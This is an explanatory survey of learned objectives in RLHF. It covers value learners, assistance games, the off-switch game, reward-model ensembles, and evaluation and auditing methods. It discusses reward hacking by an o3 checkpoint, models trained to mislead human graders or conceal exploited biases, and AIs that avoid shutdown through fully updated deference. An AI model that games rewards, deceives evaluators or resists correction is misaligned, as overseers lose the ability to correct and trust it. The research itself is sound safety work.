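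An *honest test* might distinguish reward-on-the-episode seekers from deployment-influence seekers. Developers would truthfully offer a model control over its own training process inside an isolated computer. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to deploy it. A deployment-influence seeker should behave well to protect its chances of deployment. The test fails if the model doesn't believe the offer, and developers who train models to pass the test may teach them not to believe such offers.

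Commenters disagreed about whether the toy number environment was an honest test. One argued that a model trying to get deployed wouldn't follow such an obvious hint, so o3's late checkpoint was probably pursuing reward on the episode. A researcher replied that the checkpoint often convinced itself that nobody would catch it, or that the developers wanted it to follow the hint. A model with a longer-term goal could also reason, perhaps correctly, that such minor misbehaviour wouldn't lead to extensive retraining. The researcher thought the checkpoint was too limited to pursue a hidden long-term goal coherently, but said of its motive that "we can't tell what it is".

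### Preferences that nobody wrote

Language models may also have preferences about the world that have little to do with graders. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them by asking models to choose between pairs of described outcomes. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, much as developers fit a reward model to human comparisons, but with the language model making the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ_x and a spread σ_x, and the predicted chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

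$$P(x \succ y) \;=\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted such utilities better and less often formed circles like the one in Yudkowsky's taxi example. Their preferences between gambles also came closer to expected utility. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries several times as much as lives in others.

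These utilities rank states of the world, as the cauldron robot's utility function did. They are different from the reward, since a chat reward model scores answers. Nobody wrote these utilities by hand, and if the preferences are real, they are a side effect of training on text and feedback.

Critics doubt that answers to survey questions reveal stable values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' apparent cultural values varied considerably with the format of the questions. Forced-choice questions also give a model no way to express indifference. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders, which reduced the effect of order but doesn't remove the effect of wording.

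A model could also answer consistently without pursuing anything. Its training text contains many human judgements about which outcomes are better, and a model that has learned them well can reproduce a coherent ranking. Larger models would do this more accurately, so greater coherence in larger models fits this explanation too.

Stronger evidence would come from a model's actions on unrelated tasks. If a model's preference for one outcome over another is real, changing its beliefs about which action leads to that outcome should change its actions, even when nobody asks for its preferences.

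## Uncertainty about the objective and single fitted scores

Learning an objective can mean two things. In RLHF, developers fit a single score to human judgements and optimize it. In an older proposal, an agent keeps a probability distribution over many possible utility functions while it acts, and revises it as it learns what people want. Such an agent may have a reason to ask before acting, or to let people switch it off.

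A reward model's probabilities predict how people will choose between answers, though they can be mistaken for a measure of uncertainty about the objective. If two answers get the same score, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will split evenly between them. The scores could be equal because people really did split, or because the training data contained nothing like either answer.

### A pool of utility functions

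Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement-learning agents would often work at cross-purposes to people, because their goal would be reward. His alternative, the *value learner*, starts with a pool of possible utility functions and chooses its action by

$$a^{*} \;=\; \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here *h* is a complete history of what the agent does and observes. The first sum weights each history by how likely it is after action *a*. The second averages the utility functions, weighting each by its probability given that history. The cauldron robot's rule has the same form but uses a single utility function U.

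Because P(U | h) depends on the whole history, the agent takes into account evidence it may receive later. Suppose a guest is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Serving tea immediately is worth 5 on average. If asking reduces the value by 1 and the guest answers truthfully, asking first is worth 9, so the agent asks without being specifically programmed to.

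The designers have to supply both P(U | h), which means deciding what counts as evidence about the utility function, and the pool of utility functions. If the guest wants water and no function in the pool gives water any value, the agent will never learn to serve it.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a game between a person and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Both get the same reward at every step, and it depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ. It doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own, so it can learn that someone wants coffee without wanting coffee itself.

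The game also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expected this kind of demonstration would conclude that θ was below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

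Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that once the robot can learn nothing more about θ, its best policy is to maximize the reward for the average θ, so uncertainty changes its behaviour only while it can still learn. For example, if it then believes that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3, it acts exactly as if θ were 1/6.

The two meanings of learning an objective are therefore closer than they first appear. A developer who collects comparisons, freezes the reward model and then trains a policy has ended the learning phase before the policy starts to act. At that point an ideal value learner would also optimize a single score, the average over every objective it still considered possible. The reward model in RLHF falls short when its score isn't that average, and the policy has no way to get more information.

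The assistance game also assumes that θ stays fixed, but human values change. *Value Learning* (joaolkf and RogerDearnaley) points out that a powerful AI could affect those values.

### A written reward as evidence

An agent can be uncertain about its objective even if a programmer has written one down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. In its example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying on dirt paths and off the grass. The designer forgets to include lava in the reward and tests the robot on maps without any, but the robot later encounters lava.

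If w̃ is the list of weights the designer wrote and w* is the intended list, their model assumes

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^{*}) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\tilde w)\big]\Big)$$

The vector φ(ξ) records the terrain along a path ξ, and π(w̃) gives the paths the robot would take on the *training* maps. The expectation is the true value of those paths. Designers therefore tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the maps they have in mind, and β measures how reliably they do so. No training map contains lava, so every weight for lava produces the same paths. The designer's choice therefore provides no information about lava, and the robot is as uncertain about it after applying Bayes' rule as it was before.

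Uncertainty about the objective doesn't make an expected-reward maximizer careful. Suppose the weight for crossing lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and crossing saves 4 points of travel. The average weight is 0, so the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst of several weights drawn from its distribution. The worst weight here is −10, which makes crossing a net loss of 6 points, so the robot would go around.

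In simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the ground, this robot entered the lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It also did better when it had only raw sensor readings and no feature that identified lava. The task was harder when the reward was based on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target.

Because the robot plans for the worst, it also avoids good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method requires a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and its model of the designer leaves out systematic mistakes.

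### The off-switch game

Uncertainty can also give an agent a reason to accept being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but doesn't know how much an action is worth to her. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

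Suppose the action is worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad.

| Chance that the action is good | Act immediately | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If an action is worth 10 when good and −20 when bad, and a robot thinks it has a 60% chance of being good, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. Deferring to a perfect judge, who allows the action only when it is good, is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. At 99%, deferring is still better, but only by 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

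The result in the second row changes if the judge errs 5% of the time. The judge then blocks about one good action in twenty, which lowers the expected value by about 0.5, while blocking bad actions raises it by only about 0.2. The robot therefore acts without permission. At this level of confidence, it defers only if the judge errs less than about 2% of the time. If the judge errs 5% of the time, the robot stops deferring once it is more than about 97% sure the action is good.

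Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but that hardly matters in this example. If the judge blocks a +10 action 5% of the time, then under this model she allows a −20 action only about 0.3% of the time. Deferring at 99% confidence is still worth about 9.4, because most of the loss comes from blocked good actions.

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident would refuse to defer by the same reasoning. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are boundedly rational, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

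Designers could try to keep the robot permanently uncertain, for example by having it underestimate how reliable people's information is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide.

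The numbers above show why. With a 60% chance that the action is good and a judge who errs 5% of the time, deferring is worth 5.3. If the robot can disable the switch, find out for certain whether the action is good and act only if it is, it gets 6 minus any utility it loses by finding out. It will do this whenever that loss is less than 0.7. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this as an obstacle to using uncertainty to make an AI accept correction. The people may know more than the AI about its ideal goal, but the AI can often do better by learning what they know than by letting them shut it down.

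If the AI learns correctly, the person benefits, since she gets close to 6 instead of 5.3, but it may learn the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute, describes an AI whose possible goals are all versions of filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to consult people. Once they answer "red", it no longer needs them. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed scenarios in which programmers' mistakes in specifying the set of possible rewards remove the AI's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

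Stuart Russell, who worked on assistance games with Hadfield-Menell, replied that the paperclip AI starts out certain of something false because its designers gave zero probability to every goal that doesn't involve paperclips, which they should never do. With a broad prior, the AI would stay cautious and keep asking permission. If continuing to observe people might do harm, it would have a reason to ask about that too. Russell added that a prior could exclude the true utility function and still include one that, when maximized, gave people 99.9% of the value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

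Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. It can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He expected that any learning rule people now know how to state would end up with an average utility function far from true human values. Nobody would need to switch off an AI built with a perfect rule, but if the rule had even one mistake, the AI wouldn't let anyone fix it.

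According to the blog post, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people that it can't correct. Russell's 99.9% refers to the value people receive, and an error that looks small in the utility function can greatly reduce that value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, leaving out one attribute is enough to drive that attribute to its minimum. The objection therefore refutes the claim that uncertainty makes errors in the prior harmless, but it doesn't show that uncertainty is useless, because an AI with a good prior would still ask about things it didn't know. After reviewing proposals for making AI systems accept correction, *Human Control* (2023) concludes that no known algorithm gives them an incentive to do so across plausible toy examples.

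### Preferences and biases

Even with a broad prior, an AI needs a rule for inferring what people want from what they do. Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have picked up the wrong can. The AI can infer a mistake if it already knows that he hates anchovies, but it needs a source for that knowledge.

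Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Three pairs always fit:

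- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The person is perfectly rational, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else.
- The person always does what they like *least*, and the reward function is the reverse of the previous one.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations don't help. Whatever policy an AI chooses on this basis, its worst-case loss is at least half the maximum possible loss.

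Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring simpler explanations, the usual remedy in machine learning, fails here because the three degenerate pairs are among the simplest. These pairs are little more than a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of human goals and biases is much longer. For any realistic pair, there is also another of almost the same length that reverses both the goals and the planning. To choose between pairs, an AI needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which it can't derive from observation alone.

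The Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF treats people's mistakes as random. A probability distribution over scores wouldn't by itself correct for systematic mistakes, because the comparisons are equally likely whether raters value a confident tone or are fooled by it.

The theorem doesn't make the problem hopeless in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann noted that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some normative assumptions. A reward model that starts as a language model may have learned many of these assumptions from text, though standard training on comparisons doesn't specify when to apply them.

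### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

The closest thing to a distribution over objectives in RLHF is an *ensemble* of reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons and tried three ways of combining their scores. One was the average, another was the lowest of the five, and the third was the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

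$$r(x,y) \;=\; \bar r(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(r_1(x,y), \dots, r_5(x,y)\big)$$

Suppose the models score one answer 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, and another 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9. The second answer has the higher average, 3.4 against 3.0, because one model greatly overrates it. Using the lowest score favors the first answer, 2.8 against 2. Subtracting the disagreement penalty with λ = 0.5 also favors the first answer, at 2.99 against about −0.5.

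Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement among human raters. For best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement eliminated overoptimization within the range tested. The ensembles also improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the plain average still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

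With PPO, the two pessimistic methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced the final gold reward. Four or five reward models were usually enough.

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. Coste and colleagues' five models shared a pretrained network and training data, and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. All five will therefore learn the raters' systematic errors, and an answer that every model wrongly scores at 5 has zero variance and gets no penalty. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than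 those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

The experiments with reversed labels don't test this weakness well, because the reversals are random and the gold model defines true quality. The labels therefore contain no systematic bias for the five models to share.

### The KL penalty as caution

The ordinary KL penalty can also be read as pessimism about the reward model. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a standard inequality to bound the reward model's average error on a policy's answers. If *e* is the size of the error on an answer, r* is the true reward and β is any positive number, rearranging the inequality gives

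$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^{*}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;-\; \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(e/\beta)\big]$$

The first two terms on the right are the RLHF objective for one prompt. The last term depends only on the starting policy, so training can't change it. A policy that maximizes the RLHF objective therefore also maximizes a guaranteed minimum for the true reward.

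The guarantee may be too weak to be useful. At β = 1 and a KL divergence of 10 nats, it allows an average error of more than 10 points. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the case Kwa and colleagues studied, the last term is infinite and there is no guarantee. The KL penalty is also the same for a move towards an unfamiliar kind of answer as for an equally large move among answers that the reward model scores accurately. A disagreement penalty is meant to distinguish these cases.

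### Robust optimization

Wang, Liu and Blanchet used the growth of the KL divergence differently, to decide how much to distrust the reward model. They considered every set of scores within a total distance δ of the reward model's scores and minimized the worst-case regret over them. Regret is the gap between a policy's reward and the reward of the best policy under the same scores. Standard robust optimization instead picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward.

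Suppose three answers score 2, 1 and 0.6, with a total possible error of 2 points. The worst case for any policy is an error on the answer it gives most often, so standard robust optimization ignores the ranking and gives each answer a probability of one third. Minimizing regret instead gives the top answer 80% and the second 20%. Wang, Liu and Blanchet proved that minimizing regret does at least as well as standard robust optimization whenever the reward model ranks the answers correctly. The theorem doesn't cover answers that the reward model ranks too high, which are the ones that cause overoptimization.

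In their experiments, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy without an explicit KL penalty and used a separate reward model to supply the gold reward. They compared their method with PPO and GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The table lists each method's highest average gain in gold reward.

| Method | Peak gain in gold reward | Gain in proxy reward at that point |
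|---|---|---|
| Minimizing worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Maximizing worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Minimizing regret raised the peak by about 13% compared with GRPO. A simpler version of the method reached only 1.17, so implementation details matter. None of the methods removed the gap between proxy and gold reward, and all could deteriorate if the policy moved too far.

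The ensembles' low peaks seem to contradict the results of Coste and colleagues, who compared policies after a fixed amount of optimization rather than at their peaks. By then, policies trained against a single reward model had often passed their peak. Pessimism can prevent a later fall without raising the peak. The two papers also used different models and data, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the difference in measurement.

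### Where the uncertainty is

In all these methods, the ensemble's disagreement, KL penalty or robust correction changes only the number that training uses to update the policy. The policy itself doesn't represent the uncertainty, and it can get the same update whether five reward models agree that an answer is bad or disagree about it.

A value learner has a probability distribution over possible utility functions, so it can choose questions whose answers would help distinguish between them. RLHF does not give the policy a comparable distribution, even if the reward model is an ensemble. The policy may still learn to ask for clarification or to accept being switched off if graders reward those behaviours. But the off-switch theorem gives no reason to expect this, because it applies to an agent that is uncertain about its objective and treats a person's decision as evidence about it.

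Best-of-n sampling fits the original idea better, because the system uses the reward models when it chooses an answer. A developer could have the system ask the user whenever the reward models disagree strongly. Even then, the uncertainty would be in the program that selects the answers, and the policy that wrote them would be unchanged.

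## From writing the objective to checking it

Developers who train on a learned score don't have to write down what they want, but they have more to check. People have to judge the outputs that the reward model learns from. Someone then has to check whether the reward model learned the right thing from those judgements, and whether the policy learned the right thing from the reward model. Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the next. In CoinRun, for example, the reward was correct, but the policy still ran past the coin.

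### Judging outputs

Leike and colleagues based their reward-modelling programme partly on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" could mean that it takes less labour or fewer insights. If the assumption holds, people can train a system to do things they can't do themselves. Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but checking a finished grid is trivial. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but people can quickly see whether the site works.

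Leike and colleagues acknowledged that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because checking a bare "yes" usually means working out the answer yourself. They argued that checking is again easier than answering if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to come up with.

Some things are harder to check than to produce. A computer can easily multiply two large primes, but it is hard to confirm that a large number has exactly two prime factors if you only have the number. It is also easy to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. In practice, a customer can ask for the two factors, or for a program simple enough to check, and reject anything else. That works for properties the customer knows to ask about, but someone who pays for an app and sees that it runs may never have heard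 of the security holes it could contain. Ruling out such holes also means considering every possible input, although a single example is enough to prove that one exists.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky called a version of this difficulty the *X-and-only-X* problem. Suppose developers train a system to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can run each program on many scrambled cubes, count its moves and reward the system accordingly. But a program might also manipulate the computer's memory to broadcast mobile-phone signals without affecting its score. The developers can easily test for X, that the program solves cubes, but they want a program that does X and has no hidden purpose. Yudkowsky pointed out that a careless team could start training on X immediately, while a careful team would have to solve new problems first. He thought that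 difficulties of this kind could plausibly add two years to a safe project.

Christiano agreed that reinforcement learning, though it optimizes only for X, is liable to produce a system that optimizes for something else. He again relied on a smarter overseer, which could follow the system's reasoning if, for example, the system shared weights with a model that generates explanations. He considered this a hard problem but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic. His answer means that people have to check both the program and the policy that wrote it.

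### Proofs and statements

Formal mathematics is close to the best case for evaluation. A proof checker verifies every step, so it doesn't matter if the proof is too long for anyone to read or if its author is untrustworthy. If the checker works correctly, it catches even subtle errors in the argument.

The checker can't tell whether the theorem is the one that somebody wanted. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that there are infinitely many primes and writes:

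$$\text{for every prime } p \text{ there is a prime } q \text{ with } q \ge p$$

A policy can prove this in one line by choosing q = p. The proof is valid, but it doesn't establish how many primes there are. The mathematician needed to write q > p. A policy rewarded for accepted proofs would have no incentive to point out the mistake.

The statement of a famous conjecture is usually short, and many people can read it. It is much harder to state formally that a piece of software is secure, let alone that a plan is harmless. Writing such a specification can take as much work as writing the software, so the problem of writing the objective returns.

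### Wrong answers that people accept

Explanations help a judge only if they don't also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested something close to the remedy that Leike and colleagues had suggested for yes-or-no questions. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, then wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs.

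Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and the other to general chat preferences. For programs, they set the reward to 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests. They then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

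| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly changed. After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test that the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average against 540, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead in a control experiment, correctness improved and the model's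 wrong outputs misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original paper's training code cut off passages in the question-answering task after a few hundred tokens, though the passages average about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could only score arguments on whether they sounded good, and the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly.

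They repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both the policy and the reward model full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but still truncated the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. Truncation also affected about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there.

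Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argued that truncation is common in practice and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates human raters who don't have time to check a long text.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, at least for question answering. The original result is still good evidence that training rewards persuasion when the grader can't check correctness and the policy can't achieve it. As AI systems take on harder tasks, graders will more often be unable to check the work, but the policy may well know the right answer. Neither experiment tested that combination. The programming result comes closer, since most of its problems were intact and the flaw was in a score that resembled human checking.

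### What a reward model's accuracy predicts

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it picks the better answer on a benchmark. A model with high accuracy can still give its highest score to a disastrous answer. In Gans's example, the reward model gives its highest score to C, the worst of three answers. Yet if you draw two different answers from the starting policy, it ranks them correctly about 92% of the time, because C rarely comes up. If C made up only 0.02% of the policy's answers, accuracy would be 99.9%, but a policy that maximized the score would still always choose C.

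In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) measured how well a benchmark predicts performance in practice. They collected 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The best model scored 84.1%.

Malik and colleagues then used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. They also trained a policy by reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models, and here the benchmark was much less useful. It could identify the weak reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they came from a different base model than the policy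 or had trained on different kinds of prompts. They concluded that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

The difference makes sense, because reinforcement learning moves the policy towards answers that may not resemble those in the benchmark. Benchmarks can also be poor guides for both uses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its rankings correlated at only 0.26 with results from best-of-n sampling and 0.37 with those from PPO, and two older benchmarks did worse.

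Even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a bad teacher. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while a policy-gradient update depends on the gaps between them. If three likely answers score 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, the order may be right, but the policy gets almost no signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a lower limit on the training time needed for a given improvement:

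$$\text{time} \;\ge\; c \cdot \big(\text{average variance of the reward}\big)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is over the starting policy's answers to each prompt, and c depends on the size of the improvement and other details of the training. Other things being equal, reducing the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long. Razin and colleagues also proved that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can sometimes raise the true reward faster than a perfectly accurate one. In their experiments, training on a proxy sometimes worked better than training on the true reward.

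The theorem is about speed, so it doesn't imply that an inaccurate reward model is safe. It also shows that nobody can certify a reward model without considering the policy it will train, because the same scores can separate one policy's likely answers well and another's hardly at all.

### Looking inside the scores

Another way to check a reward model is to look at which responses it scores highest. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens and others about 256,000.

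The two reward models that Christian and colleagues describe in most detail gave their highest scores to harmless words, "LOVE" in one case and "freedom" in the other. The first also gave a very high score to "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012. The lowest scores were more worrying. One model gave them to slurs and words about murder, and the other mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave extremely low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of the training data, so that a reward model learns to give the word itself a low score. Both models came from the same developer and had done well on an established benchmark.

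An exhaustive search is possible only because the answers are short. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible answers of ten tokens. Christian and colleagues used an approximate search for longer answers and found similar biases, but such a search can miss the highest-scoring answer.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used the same search method and traced differences between reward models to the language models they started from. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Part of a learned objective can therefore come from pretraining text that nobody selected for that purpose, rather than from the developers or the raters.

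Researchers can also test for particular biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five strong reward models and found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persisted despite earlier attempts to fix them. The models were also sensitive to the order of answers and to the styles of particular language models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models for features such as wordiness and vagueness, and found that their choices differed from those of most people in 39.4% of cases.

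These tests require someone to suspect a bias first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to automate this step. Its system proposed explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, and filtering left six possible biases, including a preference for redundant detail and prestigious language. Fine-tuning on data built from such findings improved three reward models on RewardHackBench, the set of deliberately flawed answers that Liu and colleagues used to test their repairs. The system would still miss a bias that doesn't affect any of the sampled pairs.

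### Checking the policy

Researchers can study how well people check a policy by planting an objective in it and seeing whether investigators can find it. In 2025, Anthropic had four human teams investigate a model it had trained to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public version of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could test their auditing methods on it.

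Because the researchers planted the objective, they can check the investigators' answers against it. But an objective that arises by accident may look quite different. Wen and colleagues found evidence of this with a *probe*, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had used one to identify the bad programs written by a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger. It scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the incorrect programs from Wen and colleagues' RLHF model. That model may not have represented which of its programs were wrong, in which case its activations would contain no sign of deception.

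Tests of behaviour have a different weakness. A policy that acts on its beliefs about what graders reward, as o3's late checkpoint often did, may behave well in any test it recognizes.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tried to avoid having to interpret a network by putting what the system learns into words. Their method changes the policy's written instructions rather than its weights. One language model attempts a batch of tasks, then a stronger one looks at the attempts and their rewards and rewrites the instructions to earn more reward. Versions that raise the reward stay in the pool for further rewriting.

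They tried this on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the reward favoured agreeing with delusional ideas, but only if the user's history suggested they trusted AI uncritically. The optimized instructions described, in plain language, strategies for exploiting these flaws. Among systems that often exploited the flaw, an AI monitor detected the strategy more reliably from these instructions than from the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. When another model deleted the offending instructions, exploitation fell and the true reward rose.

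The conditions favoured the method. Most of the runs explicitly asked the stronger model to look for exploits, and the model that deleted the instructions knew which exploit to remove. The researchers also chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning, which puts monitors of written reasoning at a disadvantage. Even so, developers can use the method to find out what a flawed reward teaches before they train any weights on it. The method also partly returns to hand-written objectives, but an AI writes the text and people edit it.

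### AI help with evaluation

When people can't evaluate a task, the usual approach is to give them help from AI. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike took the principle that evaluation is easier than generation and applied it again, to evaluation itself. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but they can much more easily confirm whether a possible bug is real once another model points it out.

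Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of 100 programs contain a serious flaw, a critic finds 80% of those flaws, and a person confirms 90% of the flaws the critic finds. The person will reject about 29 flawed programs and accept about 11, so the share of flawed programs among those accepted falls from 40% to about 16%. This is a large improvement for a customer buying programs, but it is less reassuring for training, because a policy that learns from these judgements is rewarded for the flaws that the critic or the person misses.

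AI graders that work alone offer some evidence about how good the critics are. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied graders that write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. Two graders had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks, for example 74.1% and 74.7% on one. The researchers used each grader to train a copy of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but on other tests one copy kept improving while the second collapsed.

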